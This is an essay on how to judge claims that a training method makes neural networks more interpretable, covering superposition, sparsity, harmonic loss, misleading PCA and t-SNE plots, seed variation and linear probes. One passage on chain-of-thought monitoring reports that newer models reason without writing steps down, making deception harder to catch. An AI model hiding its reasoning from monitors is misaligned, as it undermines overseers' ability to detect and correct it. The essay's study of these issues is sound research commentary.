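# What evidence should count when a training method claims to improve interpretability

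## What it means to claim that training made a model more interpretable

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Most of it examines networks that have already been trained purely for performance. A smaller group of researchers changes the training itself, hoping to produce a network that is easier to understand. Their papers usually make an interpretability claim, meaning that a model trained with a given method is easier to understand than a comparable model trained without it. The evidence ranges from plots of a network's internal numbers to experiments with human readers, and these do not all measure the same thing.

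*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the usual reason for wanting interpretable models. Nobody can test a complex system in every situation where it might fail, but if people can see its reasoning, they can at least check whether that reasoning is sound.

### Neurons, activations and superposition

A neural network takes in numbers that stand for an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous ones, and the last layer gives the output. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a particular input. All the activations of a layer together form the network's representation of that input. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, billions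 of them in a large model, until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what any one neuron is for, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) stresses that engineers design the rules of training, not the behaviours that result.

Interpretability would be fairly easy if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Some do, such as the many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detect curves. But another neuron in the same network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Anthropic (2023) cited this one as a reason to think that neurons are the wrong unit for human understanding.

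The best-known explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a network stores a feature of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, as a direction in the space of activations. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, though with some interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

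Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a pentagon no feature has a neuron to itself, so anyone who reads the neurons one at a time sees mixtures of features.

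Researchers disagree about how far this describes large networks. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. A companion paper from the same company, Goodfire, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argues on technical grounds that neurons are sparse and predictable enough to study directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, accept that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but found that it contributes two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A reply by inneratom-ai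 (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports less encouraging results. Across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep their predictions almost unchanged, but the absolute number rose. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word).

If ordinary networks are more interpretable than people thought, a special training method has less to add, and a comparison that uses weak tools to interpret the ordinary model will exaggerate the gain. Cammarata also reports that routine architectural improvements raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 from almost zero to 99–100%, with the same model size and data. Engineers made those changes to help deep layers learn, not to improve interpretability.

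### The main families of training method

Sparsity constraints limit how many parts of a network can interact. In an ordinary dense network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. A sparse method forces most weights to zero, leaving each neuron with perhaps a few dozen connections, so a person tracing a computation has fewer paths to follow. The constraint also makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took this furthest in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, with language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

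Concept bottlenecks route every prediction through a layer whose units stand for named concepts. The network first turns an input *x* into concept scores, *c* = φ(*x*), and then predicts the answer from those scores, *y* = ψ(*c*). Training needs labels for both the concepts and the answers, and it minimises the errors on both together. When ψ is a weighted sum, a reader can see exactly how much each concept contributed to the prediction. A fixed list of concepts never covers everything in the input, so later designs add unnamed units for the rest. One example is Steerling-8B, the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

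Other methods change the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. Classifiers and language models usually use cross-entropy, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability but does little to constrain how the representations are arranged. A different loss can favour some arrangements over others. Harmonic loss, for example, scores each possible answer by its distance from the representation, in the hope that the representations will form a more regular geometry.

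Penalties on explanations leave the architecture unchanged and add a term to the loss that grows when an explanation of the model has some unwanted property. These penalties often target the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed by a tiny amount. People usually want to know the effect of bigger changes, such as deleting a word. The gradient predicts those effects well only if the model is almost linear over that range, as Madsen and colleagues note. Ordinary training does not push a model toward near-linear behavior, but a penalty can.

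Training for readable text targets what a model writes, such as the chain of thought, the series of steps a reasoning model writes before its answer. A person or a second model can read these steps for signs of deception. OpenAI calls this immediately useful but warns that relying on it entirely is brittle. Later evidence supports this warning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and cites an OpenAI finding that problems are harder to catch in the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than in that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

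### The claim in full

The claim that training method M made a model more interpretable means that a given reader, with given tools and a given purpose, can understand the model more easily than an equally capable model trained without M.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so using the model to decide whom to treat would have endangered them. Suppose a team retrains such a model with a concept bottleneck and announces that it is now "more interpretable".

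Without a comparison, the announcement could mean only that people can read the new model, which may have been just as true of the old one. If it doesn't specify a reader, it could mean that a doctor finds the concept scores helpful or that an engineer can tell how the network computed them. The reader's tools matter because a doctor who sees only the scores may prefer the new model, while an engineer with access to all the activations may understand both equally well. The purpose matters too, because a bottleneck with no unit for asthma might help justify one patient's score but hide the asthma problem. And if the new model predicts deaths less accurately, it may be easier to follow simply because it has learned less.

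To test an interpretability tool, researchers hold the model fixed and compare tools, for instance two ways of labelling its neurons. To test whether a training method makes models more interpretable, they have to hold the tools fixed and vary the training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used this design. It trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. It instilled each quirk by seven training methods, tuned so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often, and then searched for the quirks with four tools that read or alter a model's internals. Success varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods mostly did not carry over from one tool, quirk or base model to another. An advantage shown with one tool on one behaviour is therefore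 weak evidence of an advantage with another tool.

### Aims and levels of evaluation

Purpose is the part of the claim that papers most often leave vague. Lipton complains that "interpretability" names several aims at once. Some people want grounds for trusting a model. Others want clues about causes in the world, assurance that the model will work in new conditions, information that helps a person make decisions, or a check on fairness. A model that serves one of these aims may not serve another.

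Lipton also separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which offers useful information without necessarily exposing the mechanism. Transparency comes in several forms. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole computation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning. Its learning algorithm is transparent if people can prove things about it, such as that it reaches a unique solution. A model can have one of these forms without the others. For example, a linear model with thousands of hand-engineered inputs has a well-understood learning algorithm but is too large for a person to step through, and a compact neural network may be easier to simulate. Lipton concludes that any assertion about interpretability should fix a specific definition first.

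Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain, or present in understandable terms, to a human, and sort the ways of testing it into three levels. The most demanding level tests explanations on a real task with real users. If the explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose, doctors should diagnose with them, and the baseline is how much human-written explanations help. The second level uses simplified tasks that lay people can do. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or state what would have to change in the input to get a different output. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. At the least demanding level, researchers use no human participants. They compute a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of nonzero weights, and treat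 a better number as better interpretability.

A proxy for interpretability is useful only to the extent that earlier evidence shows it tracks human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim require that someone has already run the human experiments. They also ask that the evaluation match the claim, so a claim that a method helps doctors needs more support than a sparsity figure. Gao and colleagues' main measure is the number of connections in a circuit, the part of a network that carries out one behaviour, and they call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

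### Faithfulness and plausibility

People can also find an explanation clear and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they may not be faithful. In some settings, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

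Good results with users do not settle whether training made a model more interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decides. Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, rank performance on the real task highest. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Better diagnoses are the right measure when the aim is to improve diagnosis, but they are not enough to establish whether a model relies on something it should not.

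Even models built to be interpretable need evidence that their explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention, a mechanism that assigns numerical weights to parts of the input. Researchers had treated it as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. Training can make the problem worse, since rewarding explanations for looking right may make them more plausible without making them more faithful. No one can measure faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the verdicts can differ between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already suggested asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

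### Equal capability and several seeds

Capability matching means comparing two models only when they perform equally well at the task they were trained for. It is needed because a network that has learned nothing is easy to describe. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser at a fixed model size improves interpretability but harms capability, so they compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, the error in predicting text during the main phase of training.

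Two models with equal loss may still be good at different things, so it is safer to match them on the behaviour under study as well, as Szablewski and colleagues did with their quirks. Equally capable models can also need different amounts of compute. Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to accept a weaker model.

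A claim that training changed a model must also rule out chance. A random seed sets a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data, and two runs that differ only in the seed can produce models that differ considerably internally. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports two such models whose internal coordinate systems were no more related than chance would predict, although their read-outs agreed closely (an R² of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The measured effect of training can also be no larger than this variation between seeds. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using an overlap score on which 1 means identical. The average was 0.9627, the same as between models that had gone through the same training with different seeds. With only three pairs in each comparison, the paper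 does not claim that the two are equivalent, but a researcher with a single run could easily have mistaken that change for an effect of the training.

To claim that a training method M improves interpretability is to claim that, averaged over several seeds, models trained with M score better than models trained without it, by more than variation between seeds would produce. Outsiders can seldom check this. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most released models come without alternative seeds, with Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions. People who propose a new training method have less excuse for not checking, since they run the training themselves and can repeat it, at least at small scale.

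## Evidence from two-dimensional plots of representations

A representation may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but people can only look at two or three. Many papers therefore support an interpretability claim with two scatter plots, one for the ordinary model and one for the model trained with the new method. Each dot is an input or token, coloured by category, and readers judge which plot is tidier. The value of that judgement depends on how the software reduced the representation to two dimensions.

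### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP keep and discard

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average representation from every point, which centres the points on zero. It then finds the direction along which the points vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A two-dimensional plot shows each point's position along the first two components and drops the rest.

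PCA also gives the explained variance, which is the share of the total variance that lies along the plotted directions. A plot with an explained variance of 95% shows nearly all the variance, while at 30% most of it lies in directions the reader cannot see. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) counts this as PCA's great advantage, because PCA's clear objective allows precise statements about the data behind a plot.

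t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to preserve neighbourhoods instead. For each point *i*, it gives every other point *j* a closeness score, exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between them. It divides each score by the sum of the scores for all the other points, so that they add up to 1. The width σ differs from point to point, and the software sets it so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses that number, called the perplexity. t-SNE then averages the closeness of *i* to *j* with that of *j* to *i*. Next, it places the points on a plane and computes their closeness there with another formula, 1/(1 + *d*²), again scaled to add up to 1. Finally, it moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of scores.

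This procedure discards absolute distances. Distant points get scores close to zero however far apart they are, and the adjustable width hides differences in density. The axes have no meaning, and the method has no counterpart to explained variance. UMAP, a popular relative of t-SNE, pulls together near neighbours from the original space and pushes apart randomly sampled pairs. Draganov and Dohn note that researchers took several years to work out what the UMAP algorithm optimises in practice.

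### Harmonic loss and its circles

The clearest case of plots used as evidence for a training method is harmonic loss, which Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, proposed as a replacement for cross-entropy. A classifier has a weight vector *wᵢ* for each possible answer. Under cross-entropy, the network multiplies *wᵢ* by the final representation *x* to get a score, and the probability of an answer approaches 1 only as its score goes to infinity, so the weights keep growing. Harmonic loss uses the distance *dᵢ* = ‖*wᵢ* − *x*‖ instead and sets

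*pᵢ* = (1/*dᵢ*ⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/*dⱼ*ⁿ)

where the researcher chooses the exponent *n*. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, as before. The probability now reaches 1 when *x* lands exactly on the weight vector of the correct answer. Training therefore has a finite target, and each weight vector can settle at the centre of its class.

One-layer networks trained on images of handwritten digits reached almost the same accuracy with the two losses, 92.50% for cross-entropy and 92.49% for harmonic loss. When drawn as images, the harmonic weights looked like the digits and were almost zero around the edges. This is good visual evidence because the two models are about equally accurate and the images show every weight without projection, although deeper networks can't be shown this completely.

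For those, Baek and colleagues propose two indicators of interpretability. One is compression, measured by the explained variance of the top principal components. The other is geometry, and in particular whether related concepts form parallelograms, as when the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". They trained small networks on five tasks whose structure is known:

- Given three corners of a parallelogram on a 5×5 grid, name the fourth.
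- Add two numbers modulo 31, meaning keep only the remainder after dividing by 31.
- Say whether two numbers below 40 leave the same remainder when divided by 5.
- In a family tree of 127 members, name a given member's parent, grandparent or sibling.
- Combine two reorderings of four objects into one.

The network stores each number, family member or reordering as an embedding, a list of 16 numbers learned during training. Baek and colleagues plotted the top two principal components of these embeddings. With harmonic loss, the plots showed a clean square grid for the grid task, a nearly perfect circle for modular addition and a tower of levels for the family tree. Among the simple feed-forward networks, only those trained with harmonic loss recovered the tree. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, formed circles about as often with harmonic loss as with cross-entropy, though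 the harmonic circles usually explained more of the variance.

Baek and colleagues conclude from averages over 20 random seeds that harmonic representations tend to be more compact. The ten feed-forward runs they plot for each task are less uniform. The table gives the average variance explained by the top two components, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Harmonic loss |
|---|---|---|
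| Fourth corner | 91% (89–92) | 100% (100) |
| Modular addition | 45% (36–51) | 92% (59–100) |
| Same remainder | 95% (86–98) | 82% (64–92) |
| Family tree | 29% (27–30) | 52% (47–55) |
| Reorderings | 38% (32–46) | 42% (27–83) |

On three tasks, the difference is far larger than the variation between seeds. On the reordering task, two of the ten runs account for the higher average, and the typical harmonic run is no more compact than the typical ordinary one. On the same-remainder task, harmonic loss scores worse on the compression measure, yet Baek and colleagues prefer its plots because the ordinary network's groups look stretched out.

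Tidy representations may well be preferable, but explained variance is a poor guide to tidiness. Five groups at equal distances from one another need four dimensions, just as four equidistant points need three. If the five remainders were arranged this way, the top two components would explain only half of the variance. High explained variance means that a representation is nearly flat, and whether that is good depends on the task.

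The same difficulty affects the language-model comparison. Baek and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on web text, one with cross-entropy loss and one with harmonic loss. The final losses were almost equal, at 3.159 and 3.146 respectively, so the comparison meets the requirement for capability matching. The researchers combined pairs of related words from twelve datasets into sets of four, such as *jump, jumped, fasten, fastened*, and measured how far each set's embeddings were from forming a parallelogram. The measure is the length of *jump* + *fastened* − *jumped* − *fasten*, divided by a typical embedding length. Across 10,000 sets, the harmonic model's embeddings came closer to forming parallelograms on all twelve datasets.

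But they measured the parallelograms after projecting the embeddings from 768 dimensions onto the first two principal components. A true parallelogram always projects to a parallelogram, but four points that don't form one can too, if the mismatch lies in the directions that the projection removes. A good score in the plot is therefore necessary for good geometry in the original embeddings, but not sufficient. The harmonic model was also trained with a peak learning rate ten times higher, so the loss was not the only difference between the training runs.

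Baek and colleagues state the claim more carefully in the version published in December 2025. The preprint's abstract says that harmonic loss enhances interpretability. They now add "i.e. geometry of representations", and they leave larger models to future work.

Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) took up part of that work in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*. They replaced the ordinary distance in the formula with others, such as the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. They tested the variants on five image datasets and on GPT-, BERT- and Qwen-style language models. On images, two of the less common distances (Bray–Curtis and Chebyshev) concentrated the variance most, while cosine gave the best balance of accuracy and concentration. On the Qwen-style model, they found no loss with a satisfactory trade-off.

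These experiments extend the result about geometry to more models, but they add little about understanding, because Miller-Golub and colleagues again measure interpretability by the variance that the top few components explain. They also report effective rank as a sign of healthy training. Effective rank is high when a representation spreads its variance over many dimensions and equals 1, the worst possible value, when the representation has collapsed onto a single line. A collapsed representation would be useless for almost any task but would get a perfect interpretability score, which is a good reason to doubt the interpretability measure.

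### What people can tell from t-SNE and UMAP plots

Plots made with t-SNE and UMAP are more common than this use of PCA. Draganov and Dohn list 45 papers that used them on a network's internal representations to check whether the network had learned the right features. The reasoning is that a network that has learned to tell classes apart should place them in different regions, and that the plot will show the gaps between those regions.

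To test this, Draganov and Dohn trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with a low learning rate and made t-SNE and UMAP plots at four points during training. The network was 72% accurate at one point and more than 90% accurate at the other three. They asked colleagues in their department to pick out the least accurate one from the plots, and about half of the answers were right. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so the plots carried some information. The test was informal, and the paper doesn't say how many people took part. Still, experts comparing the plots side by side missed a difference of about 20 percentage points in accuracy roughly half the time, and differences between two good training methods are usually subtler.

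UMAP can also hide changes in the shape of the data, or produce a different plot when the shape hasn't changed. Draganov and Dohn ran it on a flat sheet of points, the same sheet with a line of points sticking out of it, and a sheet with heavy noise in the third dimension. The three UMAP plots looked alike, although PCA showed the differences. Adding 10 or 20 points to the surface of a rolled-up sheet changed the UMAP plot considerably, even though the sheet kept its shape.

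### Why a t-SNE plot cannot show how strong a cluster is

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain one such failure exactly. Suppose someone adds the same constant *C* to every squared distance in a dataset. Each closeness score becomes

exp(−(*d*² + *C*)/2σ²) = exp(−*C*/2σ²) × exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

The extra factor is the same for all the neighbours of a given point, so it cancels when t-SNE divides by the sum of the scores. This leaves the closeness scores unchanged. t-SNE uses nothing else about the data, so the set of plots it can produce is also unchanged.

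To see how much this can hide, take two equally large clusters in which any two points of the same cluster are at distance 1 and any two points of different clusters are at distance 3. The silhouette score is a standard measure of how well separated clusters are. For each point, it compares *a*, the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, with *b*, the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

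*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The silhouette score is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that are barely separated. If points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, the score is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to √1,001 ≈ 31.64 and √1,009 ≈ 31.76. Points in different clusters are then only 0.4% further apart than points in the same cluster, and the score falls to about 0.004, but the t-SNE plot stays the same.

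Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has an "impostor" whose clusters are as weakly separated as one likes, but which has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. They built one for a well-known dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was hard to distinguish from that of the real data. Running PCA before t-SNE, a common precaution, removes the exact invariance, but they still found datasets with similar plots and very different separation. UMAP isn't exactly invariant either, but its plot of the impostor was qualitatively the same.

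t-SNE plots can also be unstable. If all points are nearly the same distance apart, which is common in high dimensions, changing the squared distances by 1% or less can produce a completely different plot. Adding a single point can have the same effect, as Bergam and colleagues showed. They drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated neatly, and then added one point at the overall average. That point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot.

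t-SNE also pulls in outliers. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. Anyone who uses such a plot to look for a few abnormal activations among thousands of normal ones should expect to miss them.

Defenders of t-SNE have a partial answer. Earlier mathematical work proved that t-SNE will show clusters if they are round and far enough apart, and Bergam and colleagues accept this. They also point out that the invariance can be useful. Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so a method that ignores such a constant can find real groups beneath the noise. In the worked example, the two groups do exist after the change, but they are tiny compared with everything else.

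However, the guarantee covers fewer cases than it seems to. In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked its assumptions on synthetic and real datasets with known clusters, and every dataset they tested violated them. They also found five real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. On the three smallest, neither changing the perplexity nor improving the optimisation helped. Another method showed the clusters clearly, but its layouts scored worse on t-SNE's objective.

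To support a claim that a training method improves interpretability, a paper needs to show that concepts are better separated in its model than in an ordinarily trained one, not just that they form clusters. Two t-SNE plots cannot show this, because very different degrees of separation can produce the same picture.

### What PCA leaves out

PCA avoids these distortions, but using it to find important features assumes that they account for more of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this assumption. They trained a small network to give two outputs for each list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy output was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, including on new lists, and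 both had the same role in its behavior because each determined one output.

In the last layer before the output, the easy feature nevertheless explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. A plot of the top two components showed two distinct clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. Someone looking at that plot would wrongly conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

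The gap in variance between easy and hard features arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier get more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, which spreads it over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in other architectures and with other optimisers, though in some combinations the bias shrank or reversed.

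If a training method that aims at compact representations raises the share of variance explained by the top two components, the network may have become simpler. But the same increase can occur if the method gives simple features more variance and leaves complicated ones unchanged in dimensions that aren't plotted.

*Representation biases*, a later essay by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), adds an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step takes encrypted numbers and produces a new encrypted number, which anyone with the key can decrypt into the correct result. A plot of the intermediate values would look like noise, even though the computation is orderly. A messy plot therefore does not prove that a system lacks structure.

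Real networks are unlikely to use such encryption. Lampinen and colleagues note that it is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar practical limits may push networks towards simpler formats. They don't recommend giving up on plots and similar analyses, because the easy features these methods find do affect the network's outputs. But they doubt that such methods will find everything, and they warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to see.

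### When the right shape is known beforehand

Plots are much stronger evidence when theory predicts their shape in advance, and modular addition is the best example. In addition modulo 31, the numbers from 0 to 30 behave like hours on a clock with 31 positions, so 30 + 1 gives 0. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes how the natural maps from such numbers into the plane place them at equal intervals around a circle. A network could memorise the sums without forming a circle, so finding one is evidence about what it learned.

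Theory also predicts the order of the points. A network can arrange the numbers around the circle at different frequencies. At frequency 1, the next point after 0 is 1. At frequency 2, each increase of 1 moves two positions around the circle, so the next point after 0 is 16, because 2 × 16 = 32, one more than a full turn of 31. An observer who didn't know the theory might think the points were in no particular order.

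Researchers also know how a network can use such circles to add. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) summarises the method that Nanda and colleagues found in earlier work. The trained network scores each candidate answer *c* for the sum *a* + *b* by adding up cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*) over a few frequencies *k*, where *p* is the modulus. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer, so that answer gets the highest score.

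A network that uses a few frequencies needs a separate circle for each one, and each circle takes up two dimensions. A network with two equally strong circles would have 50% of its variance in the top two components, and one with three would have 33%. The ordinary networks in the modular addition experiment had between 36% and 51%. Some of the variance outside the plot, which Baek and colleagues treat as unexplained, could therefore consist of further circles as regular as the first. If so, harmonic loss led the network to use fewer circles, which is a real simplification but a smaller one than the plots suggest. The two harmonic runs at 59% might also have further circles outside the plot.

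Few of the important concepts in a large language model have a predicted shape. Nobody knows what arrangement of points to expect for honesty or an intention to deceive, so a tidy plot of such a concept confirms much less.

### Checks that make a plot informative

Showing many seeds is the easiest check. Baek and colleagues did this well, with ten runs side by side for each task. On the reordering task, explained variance was 83% in one run and 27% in another, so readers shown only one of these might have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which they saw.

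A paper that shows a PCA plot should also report the variance it explains, for both the baseline and the model trained with the new method. If the plot uses t-SNE or UMAP, the paper has to measure the separation between groups in the original space, for example with the silhouette score, because the plot doesn't preserve it.

Shuffling the labels guards against seeing patterns that are not there. The researcher randomly reassigns the categories to the points many times and checks whether the real categories are better separated than the random ones. This matters most when someone has chosen the colours after looking at the data. In their preprint, Baek and colleagues searched several dozen mathematically meaningful ways of grouping the 24 reorderings in the reordering task, scored each grouping by its silhouette, and coloured the plot by the highest-scoring one. The best of several dozen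 groupings will look fairly good even on random points, so it should be compared with the best grouping that the same search finds after shuffling. A plot from an untrained network is a useful control for the same reason. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature could be read off the activations with at least 98% accuracy before any training.

The last check is to intervene by changing the structure shown in the plot and seeing whether the network's answers change. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) does this for addition modulo 31, the same task as in the harmonic loss experiments. It ranks the frequencies in a network's first layer by strength, keeps or removes the strongest, and compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy for randomly chosen frequencies, using 20 random draws per network. The networks relied on a small set of frequencies, which a circle in a plot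 could only suggest. However, Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually intervene on structures that a method such as PCA has already found. A successful intervention confirms that those structures matter, but the network may also depend on others that the plot didn't show.

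## Evidence from probe accuracy and disentanglement scores

A probe can find structure that a two-dimensional plot leaves out, because it can use every dimension of a representation. For example, the hard feature was invisible in the plot by Lampinen and colleagues, but the network's output layer computed it from a weighted sum of the preceding activations, so a probe of the same form could have recovered it. Someone proposing a training method can therefore train identical probes on the new model and an ordinary one, and argue that the model with the higher probe accuracy represents a concept more clearly.

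### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as words with their parts of speech. The researcher runs them through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the list of activations *h* at one layer. The probe then computes

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

Each row of *A* holds the weights for one label, *b* holds a constant for each label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only *A* and *b*. The probe's accuracy is the share of new examples for which the right label gets the highest probability.

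A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained linear probes on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. The probes identified a word's part of speech with 92.3% accuracy and its named-entity label (person, place and so on) with 93.5%. Always guessing the most common label would give 31.8% for part of speech but 86.1% for named entities, so the named-entity result is much less impressive than it looks.

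### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe might also learn the task from its own training labels, without relying on anything the network has worked out about language. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented a task that only the probe could have learned. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 part-of-speech tags at roughly their usual frequencies, and kept the tag the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

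selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang compared two probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, which gives a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

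The two probes also made different mistakes. The neural network often labelled names ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plurals. The linear probe did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the more powerful probe was itself combining separate cues for plurals and names.

Representations can rank differently on selectivity than on probe accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang explain that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe used them as a shortcut. If a new training method raised probe accuracy by half a point, the gain could also come from a shortcut like this.

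An untrained control tests whether the network's architecture or input format produces the score without any learning. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with a random network. A linear probe on the random network still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, only 0.9 points below the probe on ELMo's trained first layer. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, a comparable probe scored 79.9% on the random network and 89.7% on the trained first layer. Training that layer therefore added little to the part-of-speech score and much more to the dependency score. The control was only partly untrained, because the random network received word embeddings from the trained ELMo. When a training method also changes the architecture, each architecture needs its own untrained control.

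*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language. The word *love* can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where the ranking from a control task looks wrong. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, less than 20 points below its real score. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how much information it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe, so a probe's complexity counts against it.

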